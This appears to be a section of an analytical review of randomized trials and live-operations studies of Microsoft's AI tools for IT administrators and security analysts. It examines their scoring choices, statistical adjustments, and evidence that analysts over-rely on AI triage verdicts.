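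Results from head office may not apply to caseworkers. Policy officials spend much of their day on documents, emails and meetings, which Copilot was built for. Caseworkers spend more of theirs in a specialised system that holds claimants' records, where an assistant for Word and Outlook can't do much. They may also have less freedom to accept a rough draft, because someone may lose money they are entitled to if a decision letter leaves out a detail, whereas a colleague may ask about a detail missing from a policy official's summary.

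Casework would be much easier to measure than policy work. The Department for Work and Pensions had to ask policy staff how they felt about their output because there is no obvious way to count it. An office that handles claims can record how many it decides, how long each one takes and how many decisions it later has to correct. A department could give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its offices and compare their records with those of the other half a few months later.

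## IT administrators: two randomized trials

IT administration is one of the few kinds of administrative work where researchers have run randomized trials of generative AI. Microsoft published two trials of its own products, in October 2024 and October 2025. The first tested an assistant that answers administrators' questions, and the second tested an agent that proposes changes to an organisation's security rules. In both, people with the tool were faster and more accurate, but the size of the gains depends heavily on how Microsoft chose and scored the tasks.

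### What these administrators do

Identity administrators control who can sign in to an organisation's systems and what each person can open. They create accounts for people who join, give them access to the programs they need, and disable the accounts when they leave. They also work out why sign-ins fail and review whether people still need the access they have. Microsoft's *Study guide for Exam SC-300*, written for people who do this job with Microsoft's software, lists dozens of such duties. Device administrators look after laptops and phones. According to Microsoft's description of the role, they deploy the devices and manage their apps, updates and security. Microsoft's program for identities is Entra, and its program for devices is Intune.

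A conditional access policy is a rule that Entra applies after someone enters a correct password but before it lets them in. At its simplest, the rule is an if-then statement. In an example from Microsoft's *Implement Conditional Access policies*, if a payroll manager wants to open the payroll application, then she must complete multifactor authentication. This means proving her identity in a second way, such as by approving a prompt on her phone. According to Microsoft's *What is Conditional Access?*, the "if" part can also depend on the person's group, location or device, and the "then" part can block access altogether.

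Each rule is easy to read, but an organisation can have many that overlap. A rule that names particular applications won't protect those the company buys later. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns that overlapping or conflicting conditions can leave people without the protection an administrator intended. Mistakes can also lock staff out of their work.

Administrators can check their rules against a zero-trust baseline, which is a minimum set of rules based on the principle that a system shouldn't trust people or devices just because of where they are. NIST, the US standards agency, describes zero trust as requiring explicit authorization each time someone uses a resource.

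CISA's baseline, for example, requires federal agencies to block legacy authentication, older sign-in methods that don't support multifactor authentication. With those methods, a stolen password can be enough to get in. To comply, an administrator first checks whether any of the organisation's applications still use them, then writes a rule that blocks them for all users and applications. CISA recommends starting a new rule in report-only mode, which records what the rule would have done without enforcing it, and testing it thoroughly before switching it on.

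### An assistant in the admin console

Bono and Xu tested Security Copilot, a different product from the Copilots for programming and office work. It searches and summarises the records in Entra and Intune, so an administrator can ask why a sign-in failed instead of reading through the logs. They recruited 182 freelancers and dropped one who finished implausibly fast and scored worse than guessing. The other 181 earned $70 to $130 for about two hours of work, depending on their combined speed and accuracy.

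Many of the participants were beginners, although the paper's title refers to IT administrators. The only requirements the paper lists for participants are good English and a good reputation on the freelancing site. Of the 181 participants, 93 had at most a year of experience in device management, the subject of two of the three scenarios. Of those 93, 49 also had at most a year of experience in identity management.

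The three scenarios were:

- Sign-in troubleshooting: find out who signed in with a compliant device on a given date and which conditional access policies made sign-ins fail, then summarise one user's sign-ins.
- Device policy management: describe how a given policy would affect users, and answer four multiple-choice questions about policy settings.
- Device troubleshooting: identify which settings on a device broke the company's rules, and which policies might be causing a problem with a device.

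Each of the 11 questions was worth one point. The table's times for the group without Copilot are estimates of how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy.

| Type of question | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Change in score | Minutes without | Minutes with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (4 points) | 1.80 | 2.01 | +12% (not significant) | 9.6 | 12.0 | +25% |
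| Select all that apply (4 points) | 2.71 | 3.30 | +22% | 20.1 | 15.3 | −24% |
| Free response (3 points) | 0.67 | 1.66 | +146% | 43.8 | 17.0 | −61% |
| All questions (11 points) | 5.18 | 6.97 | +34.53% | 63.1 | 44.3 | −29.79% |

Copilot helped most with free-response questions, where people had to find the relevant facts in several places and write them up. Bono and Xu conclude that the benefit grows with task complexity. The percentage gains exaggerate this pattern, because people without Copilot found only 22% of the relevant facts, so even a moderate gain is a large percentage of their score. But the order stays the same if we measure the gain as a share of the available points: 5 percentage points for multiple choice, 15 for select-all-that-apply and 33 for free response.

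The scoring of the free responses probably favoured Copilot, though. The AI grader only counted key facts, and the paper describes no penalty for false or irrelevant statements, so the score measured recall but not precision. Someone who pastes in a long summary from Copilot will cover many of the facts on the list, while someone typing by hand, who doesn't know what is on the list, will include only the facts she considers important.

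The three free-response questions account for more than half of the extra points. Without them, the gain in accuracy falls from the headline 35% to about 18%. Bono and Xu advise practitioners to look at the results by task instead of the average, and admit that it is hard to say which type of question best reflects an administrator's work.

### When Copilot was slower

On multiple-choice questions, people took 25% longer with Copilot, partly because Copilot takes longer to answer than an ordinary page takes to load. People were also slowest on the first of these questions, probably because they were learning how to use Copilot for them. When Bono and Xu left that question out, the difference in time was no longer significant.

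The adjustment for accuracy didn't help here, because the line fitted to the group without Copilot sloped downwards. Bono and Xu suggest that people who knew the answer gave it at once, while the others searched the internet without learning much.

The headline time saving also depends on how the researchers group the questions before adjusting. The adjusted times without Copilot for the three types of question add up to 73.6 minutes, but the adjusted time for the whole test is 63.1 minutes. Using the sum would raise the saving from 30% to 40%. Neither figure is obviously wrong, so the reported saving of 29.79% is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

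### What the comparison group used and felt

A quarter of the people without Copilot said afterwards that they had used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. Bono and Xu say this makes their estimates conservative, which is true if the aim is to compare AI with no AI. But ChatGPT had no access to the simulated company's records unless someone copied them in, so much of Copilot's advantage may come from its direct access to the data. This matters to a company whose staff already have a chatbot and which is deciding whether to pay for a built-in assistant as well.

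The trial doesn't settle whether AI helps beginners most. People with less than three years' experience gained more accuracy than the more experienced group in both identity and device tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. On device tasks, the more experienced group saved more time (30% compared with 13%), which Bono and Xu attribute to the odd results on the multiple-choice questions.

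Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Copilot saved 18 minutes on average, but 64.5% of its users thought it had saved them more than 20 minutes, and 41.9% thought more than 30. The two groups felt almost equally effective (88.3 out of 100 with Copilot, 87.9 without), but the Copilot group earned 63% of the available points and the other group only 47%. The group without Copilot also found the work much more draining. A staff survey could have picked up the difference in effort but would have missed the difference in accuracy.

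Bono and Xu acknowledge that no laboratory can fully reproduce live operations and call for field experiments. Microsoft reports a 54% cut in the time organisations take to resolve device policy conflicts, but that figure comes from live records rather than a randomized trial.

### An agent that proposes rules

The 2025 trial tested Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which looks for users and applications that an organisation's rules don't protect. According to Microsoft's documentation, it runs once a day and scans for users and applications added in the previous 24 hours. It also looks for similar rules that an administrator could combine.

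Bono and colleagues again recruited freelancers, but this time required some experience in identity management, and 129 of the 162 had more than three years of it. They randomly gave about half of them access to the agent's suggestions. In the end, 79 people completed the tasks with the agent and 83 without it. There were four tasks, each worth one point:

- Policy Merge: find two similar policies to combine, explain why, and describe the combined policy. Finding both policies earned one point and finding one earned half a point.
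- Missing Baselines: given a list of zero-trust baseline policies, identify which ones the organisation lacks. The score was the F1 score.
- Phased Rollout: plan how to introduce a rule that blocks legacy authentication, by choosing which groups of staff it should cover in each of the first four phases. The fifth phase covers everyone. An AI model graded the plans.
- Add New Users: find new staff whom the existing policies don't cover and add them to the right policy. Choosing the right policy and at least half of the right people earned one point, and anything less earned nothing.

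| Task | Score without agent | Score with agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Merge | 0.44 | 0.60 | +51% |
| Missing Baselines | 0.15 | 0.46 | +204% |
| Phased Rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | +18% |
| Add New Users | 0.49 | 0.76 | +54% |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 | +48% |

All of these gains were statistically significant. The 51% gain for Policy Merge is adjusted for differences in experience between the groups, and without that adjustment it is 36%. The scoring for Add New Users was generous, because someone could get full marks while leaving almost half of the new staff unprotected, which a security team would probably consider a failure.

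### Finding the missing policies

Missing Baselines had both the largest gain and the worst scores. The F1 score of 0.46, which Bono and colleagues call modest, could mean, for example, that people found 46% of the missing policies and that 54% of the policies they reported as missing were already in place. The paper doesn't report what share of the listed policies were missing, but if it was 30%, someone who ticked every box would also score 0.46.

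The score of 0.15 without the agent is so low that it probably doesn't reflect what administrators can do. They spent an average of 4.5 minutes on this task, compared with 16 on the rollout plan, and 4.5 minutes is too short to audit an organisation's security rules properly. The bonuses rewarded speed as well as accuracy, so people who found the task hard had good reason to guess and move on. An employer who wanted a proper audit would give them more time.

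Software without generative AI can also do some of this work. CISA's baseline marks the policies that a tool called ScubaGear can check automatically. The analyst Miller notes in *What Tools Can Help Me Deploy and Manage Conditional Access?* (2025) that an older Microsoft reporting tool gives results similar to the agent's in some cases, although it doesn't suggest how to fix the gaps. Participants without the agent were free to use other tools, but they had little reason to set one up for a short test. A trial that gave everyone an automatic checker would give a much better measure of what the agent adds.

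Microsoft also reports that the agent finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month in live use. This average doesn't measure how many gaps the agent missed or how many the customers would have found without it.

### How a 35% time saving became 43%

Bono and colleagues report these times, in minutes:

| Task | Without agent | With agent | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Merge (correct answers only) | 32.58 | 13.02 | 60% |
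| Missing Baselines | 4.46 | 3.29 | 31% |
| Phased Rollout | 16.42 | 11.39 | 37% |
| Add New Users (correct answers only) | 16.60 | 9.12 | 45% |
| Total | 61.86 | 40.40 | 43% |

The agent group took 40.40 minutes in total, 21.46 minutes (34.7%) less than the unaided group's 61.86. The paper reports 43% because it estimates the time saved at equal accuracy. The researchers fitted a line to the unaided group's results to predict how long that group would have needed to match the agent group's score of 2.66, instead of its own 1.80, and compared that prediction with the agent group's time.

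The paper doesn't print the equation of the line, but the published figures are enough to reconstruct it roughly, assuming that the 43% is a share of the predicted time, as in the 2024 trial:

1. If 40.40 minutes is 43% less than the predicted time, the predicted time is 40.40 / 0.57, or about 70.9 minutes.
2. A line fitted in this way always passes through the group's averages, which are 1.80 points and 61.86 minutes.
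3. The line therefore rises by about 9 minutes (70.9 − 61.86) over 0.86 points (2.66 − 1.80), or roughly 10.5 minutes per point.

This gives time = 43 + 10.5 × score. The estimated saving is 70.9 − 40.4 = 30.5 minutes. Of this, 21.5 minutes is the measured difference between the groups, and the other 9 minutes is extra time predicted from the line rather than measured.

The prediction relies on a small part of the group. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, only about 15 of the 83 people without the agent scored 2.66 or higher. The 35% is safer to quote because it is just the difference between the two groups' average times and doesn't depend on the line.

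The 43% figure is already adjusted for the agent's better answers, so quoting it alongside the 48% gain in accuracy counts the accuracy twice. The figures to report together are 35% less time and 48% higher scores. In a post for a security conference, Microsoft (2026) wrote that administrators worked "43% faster and 48% more accurately when identifying configuration weaknesses". That doesn't mention that the 43% is adjusted for accuracy, and the 48% covers all four tasks, including the rollout plan.

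The times for the four tasks don't add up to the totals, because the times for Policy Merge and Add New Users cover only people who answered correctly, while the totals cover everyone. The task times add up to 70.06 minutes without the agent, compared with a total of 61.86, and to 36.82 minutes with it, compared with a total of 40.40.

Subtracting the other two tasks from the totals gives the average time that everyone spent on Policy Merge and Add New Users together, whether or not they got them right. Without the agent, it was about 41 minutes, compared with 49 for correct answers, so people who got the tasks wrong tended to be quicker. Many had probably given up. With the agent, it was about 26 minutes, compared with 22 for correct answers, so people who got them wrong tended to be slower. They may have ignored the agent's suggestions or had trouble using them.

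### How the product shaped the test

Everyone who wrote the two papers worked for Microsoft. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but several of the researchers' choices about what to test and how to score it favour the product.

The most important limitation is that the four tasks in the 2025 trial are the four things Microsoft built the agent to do. An employer therefore can't estimate from the results how much of an administrator's week the tool would save. The same limitation applies to the consulting study, whose 18 tasks researchers chose because GPT-4 was good at them.

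Bono and colleagues also scored Policy Merge with the same evaluation that Microsoft uses to judge the agent in live operation. They explain that the task has only one correct answer. If so, any fair evaluation would give the same scores, but Microsoft decided what counts as correct. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent can combine two policies if they differ by no more than two conditions or controls. An administrator might have good reasons to keep such policies apart, or to combine others.

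The rollout task has a similar problem. Under the grading instructions, good practice requires five phases, starting with small, low-risk groups and expanding from there. Microsoft describes the agent's own rollout plans in almost the same terms. The advice is sensible, but an agent built to follow it will naturally do well when the grader rewards plans that follow it.

The AI grading is a bigger concern in the 2024 trial than in the 2025 one. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites research showing that AI graders tend to favour long answers and text they wrote themselves. Bono and Xu reduced this risk by having the grader count facts, but the answers it graded still produced over half of the gain in accuracy. In the 2025 trial, AI graded only the rollout plans, and leaving them out would raise the overall gain from 48% to 69%. The paper is unclear about how the plans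 were graded, though. The main text gives 20% of the marks for the participant's reasoning and 5% for safety and the ability to undo the change, while the instructions in the appendix give no separate marks for either.

#### Experience and setting

The two groups in the 2025 trial differed in experience. All five people with less than a year of experience had the agent, while 20 of the 28 people with one to three years did not. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. Dropout is one possible cause, because the paper counts only people who completed the tasks. Beginners without the agent may have given up, which would make the agent's benefit look smaller than it was. Bono and colleagues report that experience made a significant difference only to accuracy on Policy Merge, and that the result there holds with or without adjusting for it. The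 imbalance probably didn't create the gains, but it would be good to know how many people started.

They use the same finding to defend the use of freelancers, arguing that if experience hardly matters, in-house administrators should get similar results. This is less convincing, because years of experience elsewhere don't measure how well administrators know their own organisation. In-house staff, unlike freelancers, know things such as which old application will stop working if they block legacy authentication.

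The simulated organisation was also small. Bono and colleagues suggest that the agent might help more in a larger one, because with so few policies people could easily spot overlaps without it. However, according to Microsoft's documentation, each run can cover at most 300 users, 150 applications and four pairs of similar policies. The authors also accept that real workplaces have obstacles missing from a simulation, including compliance rules and the cost of fitting the agent into existing systems.

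The trial may understate the agent's value in one respect, because everyone without the agent had instructions to look for gaps. In a busy IT department, months may pass before anyone looks. Office 365 IT Pros' *Bringing Artificial Intelligence to Entra ID Conditional Access* (2025), an independent commentary, calls some of Microsoft's early claims about the agent "a little misleading" but supports the idea because the agent keeps checking when people don't. It also notes that the agent uses computing capacity, which cost $4 an hour per unit at the time. Microsoft has since included Security Copilot in its more expensive business licences, so for some customers the agent now mainly requires staff time to review its suggestions.

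### Did people check the suggestions?

Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure over-reliance on the agent. They write that administrators seemed to spend less time searching and put more effort into validation and decisions, but they report no data on how much anyone checked. Participants in this trial could earn the highest bonus by copying the agent's suggestions as fast as possible, provided the suggestions were right. The accounts were read-only, so nobody could break anything by accepting a bad suggestion.

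The paper also doesn't report how the agent would have scored by itself, so the 0.46 on Missing Baselines is hard to interpret. If the agent alone would have scored 0.9, people ignored a lot of good advice, and an employer would train staff to use the agent more. If it would have scored 0.46, people may have added nothing to it, and an employer would train them to trust it less.

People often fail to correct AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions could easily apply to IT administrators. Checking a policy takes effort, and Security Copilot users in the 2024 trial gave an average of 97 out of 100 when asked whether they would want it next time.

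Checking the agent's proposals is essential because the administrator who approves them is the main safeguard against bad ones. Miller advises customers to examine the agent's policies for poor design choices before applying them. The 40 minutes in the trial included neither that review nor the testing CISA recommends.

Microsoft could measure over-reliance by planting mistakes in some of the suggestions. For example, a proposed policy could omit the exception for the emergency accounts that administrators use when everyone else is locked out. The researchers could then count how many people approve the policy and measure how much time those who catch the mistake still save.

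## Security analysts: trials of incident response and phishing triage

In a third trial, Microsoft did plant mistakes in an agent's output. The agent was built for security analysts, who watch an organisation's systems for attacks, usually in a team called a security operations centre. Software alerts them to odd sign-ins and suspicious files, and employees report emails that may be phishing, or attempts to trick someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. The analysts' first task is triage, or sorting real attacks from false alarms.

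Most reported emails are false alarms. In a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, only 11 were malicious. An analyst judges each email by checking who sent it, where its links lead, and what its attachments do when opened in an isolated environment. These checks waste a few minutes when the email is harmless, but missing an attack can let an intruder into the network.

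Many security teams can't investigate every alert they receive. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. A vendor sponsored the paper, but the arithmetic is right. The backlog matters for judging AI triage because an alert that an agent closes might otherwise go unread.

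### Four incident tasks

Microsoft's earliest security trial tested Security Copilot, the assistant that Bono and Xu later gave to IT administrators. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) covered 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 security professionals over the following winter. Participants investigated two simulated attacks, one with ransomware and one with fraudulent emails. They summarised an incident, worked out what an attacker's scripts did, answered questions about an incident report and chose how to respond.

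| | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice score, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

Copilot raised multiple-choice scores by 35% among novices and 7% among professionals. At equal accuracy, it saved novices 26% of their time and professionals 23%. But on the response task, which was the shortest, professionals took 26% longer with Copilot, perhaps because it often took more than 20 seconds to open.

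Strangely, novices scored higher than professionals on the summaries, both with and without Copilot. As in Bono and Xu's trial, an AI grader counted only key facts, so professionals may have scored lower because they were brief.

Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues note that many in the group without Copilot gave up. They also expect smaller gains in real work, because they had matched the tasks closely to what Copilot could do.

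### Twenty-five emails and three groups

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that reads reported emails and judges each one malicious or harmless. He recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and randomly assigned them to three groups:

- Control (52 people) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- Aware (56 people) got the emails the agent had flagged as malicious first. They saw its verdict and a short explanation for each email.
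- Blind (59 people) got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to see how people would react to mistakes. Each analyst's queue of 25 contained four malicious emails that the agent had flagged and 19 harmless ones that it had cleared. The other two were a harmless email marked malicious and a malicious email marked harmless with a plausible explanation. This gave the agent 80% precision and 80% recall, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft finds on large samples.

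Pay ranged from $35 to $85 for an honest attempt, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one point for a harmless one.

### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that analysts would read only the flagged emails. In the trial, everyone reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figure by counting only the Aware group's work on the flagged ones.

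The assumption matches Microsoft's documentation, which says the agent closes reports that it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. But it also means that most of the gain follows from arithmetic. If 11.8% of reported emails are malicious and the agent is always right, every email it leaves open is malicious. The share of malicious emails is then 1 / 0.118, or about 8.5, times as high among those emails as in the full queue. In general, this ratio is the agent's precision divided by the share of reported emails that are malicious.

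| Share malicious | Agent's precision | Flagged pile is richer by | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 8.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 6.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The reported gain in every row is about three quarters of the enrichment, because analysts spent longer on each flagged email than the control group spent on an average one. The last row, Bono's pessimistic scenario, is the only one whose assumptions match the queues people worked through.

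Missed attacks don't lower this measure, because the formula includes the agent's precision but not its recall. An agent that caught only one attack in ten would score as well as one that caught them all, if everything it flagged was malicious.

Bono repeated the calculation for the Blind group to separate the effect of skipping emails from the effect of seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. Skipping accounted for 83% of the gain and the verdicts and explanations for 17%, in both the headline and pessimistic scenarios. He attributes the larger share to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue", but the savings come from leaving most of the emails unread rather than from reordering them. Any equally accurate filter would give most of the same gain, even without explanations.

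When people did read everything, the agent saved little time, if any. The Aware group took 50.5 minutes to finish the queue and the control group took 56.9, an 11% difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

Bono's table of times wrongly labels every figure as seconds per email. It gives the Aware group 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus". Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 come to 50, so 50.5 must be the total for the queue. The unit must be minutes, since nobody can open a folder of files and investigate an email in 2.8 seconds. The mistake doesn't affect the ratios.

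### The agent alone did better

Bono also reports that the agent raised the F1 score by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. This figure is again based on the assumptions that analysts skip cleared emails and that the agent makes no mistakes. Such an agent would score 1.00 alone, and the combined score is lower because analysts rejected 12% of the attacks it had correctly flagged. With an agent that is right 80% of the time, the combined score is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the agent alone.

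The 77% therefore mostly measures how much better the agent was than hurried people working without it. The control group flagged more harmless emails than malicious ones. The result isn't a reason for companies to remove the analysts, who also have to deal with the attacks they confirm.

### When the agent wrongly cleared an attack

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed the wrongly cleared email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. The gap of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

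Bono found no such deference to "malicious" verdicts. The Aware group accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, while the control group judged 48% of the same kind of email malicious without any prompting. The Aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, so he concludes that they weren't accepting the agent's warnings without checking them. That is plausible, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the trial could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

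He recommends letting the agent close the emails it clears. He argues that analysts tend to agree with it about those emails anyway, so having them check takes a lot of time and adds little protection. But a company could use the same result to justify keeping the review and hiding the agent's verdict. Reviewers are there to catch the agent's mistakes, and people became much worse at this once they had seen its verdict. The control group, which did not see the verdict, caught 83% of these emails.

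The published percentages allow a rough comparison of the options for one queue of 25 emails, five of them malicious:

| | Attacks caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 20 | Analyst minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57 |
| Agent's verdicts shown, everything reviewed | 4.1 | 3.2 | 51 |
| Agent's verdicts shown, cleared emails skipped | 3.5 | 0.5 | about 16 |
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

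Reviewing the emails the agent cleared takes about 35 minutes per queue and catches an average of about half an attack more, so each extra catch takes a little over an hour. Many companies would spend that time to stop someone stealing an employee's password. But if the agent missed attacks a tenth as often, each extra catch would take more than ten hours, and the analysts would probably be more useful elsewhere.

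Bono's claim that skipping doesn't reduce protection is too strong. One of his research questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 percentage points of the manual level. With an 80% accurate agent, recall was 9 points lower in the raw averages and 4 points lower after an adjustment for experience. The adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small for that to show that recall stayed within about 3 points.

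#### Was the deference unreasonable?

The Aware group had some reason to defer to the agent, because Bono had correctly told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time. They also correctly judged 86% of the harmless emails that received this verdict, compared with 65% in the control group.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, distinguishes the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to raise an alarm. It measures the ability as

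d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless items flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For the cleared emails, d′ is about 1.2 for the Aware group (54% and 14%) and 1.3 for the control group (83% and 35%). These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that the verdicts mainly made analysts less willing to raise an alarm, rather than less able to recognise an attack.

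Hiding the verdict might not bring the catch rate back to 83%, because people are bad at spotting rare things. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails in a simulated clerical job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. The attacks succeeded most often when they were rarest. Malicious emails made up 20% of the control group's queue but only 5% of the emails the agent had cleared, and a better agent would reduce that share further.

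The Blind group could help settle this, because it saw the same emails in the same order without any verdicts. But Bono doesn't report how often that group missed the planted emails.

The planted mistakes also involved ordinary malicious emails, which the agent had caught before Bono changed its verdicts. The attacks a real agent misses are probably harder to recognise, so analysts might miss more of them with or without its advice.

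### Other evidence on wrong verdicts

Radiologists have deferred even more strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure can't be compared with the 46% in the phishing trial, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right.

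People may defer more to automated advice when they have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive trust in such advice and four that did not. The evidence of excessive trust was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task and they still deferred, though he paid them partly for speed.

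Trust also seems to change with experience of the tool. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that participants in a simulated triage task checked recommendations less after a run of correct ones, while those who met an early mistake stayed suspicious. They give no sample size or effect sizes, so this is weak evidence. If it holds in practice, a trial with 25 emails could understate how much an analyst defers to a reliable agent after months of use.

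Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations. The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it "again and again". Most interviewees thought that AI should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person, but this approach helps less if the analyst never sees the emails the AI clears.

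A trial of a rival product offers little reassurance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an agent from Dropzone AI and advertises investigations that were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the 148 participants investigated two alerts. Accuracy was 97% with the agent and 86% without it on one alert, and 85% and 81% on the other. Those are relative gains of 13% and 5%, well short of the advertised 22 to 29%.

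The article also treats the two groups' similar confidence as a sign that people weren't relying on the agent too much, but someone who wrongly trusts an agent can feel as confident as someone who has checked its verdicts. Giving people wrong verdicts, as Bono did, is a better test.

### How often agents miss attacks

An AI agent's miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to catch, mostly determines whether analysts can safely leave its cleared alerts unread. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI systems that triaged alerts without human help. Among systems with the same underlying model and access to the same evidence, miss rates ranged from 3.1% to 40.4%, depending on the design. The best design made the agent commit to an explicit conclusion, used a separate process to review that conclusion, and required stronger evidence to close an alert. The paper still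 recommends human review for high-impact decisions.

Microsoft has since extended its phishing agent, in preview, to some alerts about compromised accounts and cloud systems. The agent also closes these alerts when it classifies them as false alarms. Bono's trial covered only emails, so it provides no estimate of how many attacks the agent would miss among these alerts.

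## IT and security work in live operations

In laboratory trials, Microsoft's Security Copilot saved IT administrators and security analysts roughly a quarter to a third of their time on tasks Microsoft had chosen. Microsoft used records from its security and device software to check whether customers get similar savings in ordinary work. These records cover hundreds of organisations and hundreds of thousands of real cases, far more than any laboratory trial. But each organisation decided for itself whether to use Copilot, so those that did may have improved for other reasons.

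### Security incidents at 177 organisations

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) measured how long security teams took to resolve incidents between March and August 2024. An incident here is a group of related alerts that an analyst investigates together. They timed each incident from when an analyst first opened it until someone marked it as resolved, so the measure includes any breaks in between but not the wait before the incident was opened.

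To build a comparison group, the researchers estimated how likely each organisation was to adopt Copilot, based on its industry, country, Microsoft licences and a few other characteristics. They then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimated likelihood was closest, a method called propensity score matching. This produced 89 adopters and 88 non-adopters (two adopters shared a match), with 95,522 incidents between them. Difference-in-differences gave these estimates:

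| Time since adoption | Change in resolution time | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First month | +3% | 0.82 |
| Second month | −13% | 0.40 |
| Third month and later | −30% | 0.049 |

Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations need time to learn how to use Copilot. That is plausible, but the 30% saving is only just significant at the 5% level. Its standard error means the data are compatible with a saving of anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%. The researchers also tested three periods. If Copilot had no effect, three independent tests would still produce at least one statistically significant result about 14% of the time.

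The trend may also come from a change in which organisations the estimates cover. An organisation that adopted Copilot in July or August had no third month in the data, so the 30% comes only from earlier adopters, who may have been keener to use it.

The researchers dropped incidents that took more than 12 hours, because shift changes and new priorities can delay those. They also dropped adopters that had used Copilot fewer than 200 times. That excludes customers who tried the product and gave up on it, so the estimate isn't an average for all paying customers. Changing either limit made little difference. But they had also removed very short incidents, without stating how short, and when they included those, the saving fell to 23% and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16).

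### Converting logarithms to percentages

Very short incidents matter so much because the researchers analysed the logarithm of the resolution time. This was a sensible choice because when attacks become harder to investigate, every team's times should rise by a similar percentage, not a similar number of minutes. If one team's average rises from 10 to 12 minutes, we'd expect a team that averaged 100 to reach 120, not 102.

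The results of such an analysis need converting before they mean anything to a manager. Microsoft's later study of device settings, for example, reports a coefficient of −0.784. This is the logarithm of the time with Copilot minus the logarithm of the time without it. To convert it:

1. Undo the logarithm to get the ratio of the two times: exp(−0.784) = 0.457.
2. Subtract 1 to get the change: 0.457 − 1 = −0.543, or 54% less time.

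A problem that would have taken 10 hours therefore takes about 4.6. Someone who read the coefficient directly as a percentage would wrongly report a 78% reduction in time. The mistake hardly matters for small effects, since a coefficient of −0.05 means 4.9% less time.

The converted figure still isn't the percentage of hours saved, because averaging logarithms gives every incident's percentage change the same weight. If a team has a 10-minute incident and a 600-minute one, and Copilot halves the short one but doesn't change the long one, the converted figure is a 29% reduction. The team's total time falls from 610 minutes to 605, or less than 1%. Microsoft describes its 30% as a reduction in "mean time to resolution", but that doesn't mean a security team's total hours would fall by that much.

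### Four more measures

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, examined four other outcomes in records from April 2024 to March 2025:

- Alerts per incident: fewer alerts may mean that analysts stopped an attack earlier.
- Reopened incidents: reopening an incident suggests that the first decision was wrong.
- Data-loss alerts: the software might block an employee from copying a sensitive document to a USB stick and alert an administrator, who decides whether the alert is true or false. False ones are common enough to be a nuisance. For example, a rule that protects people's addresses might flag an email about the novel *The Road*.
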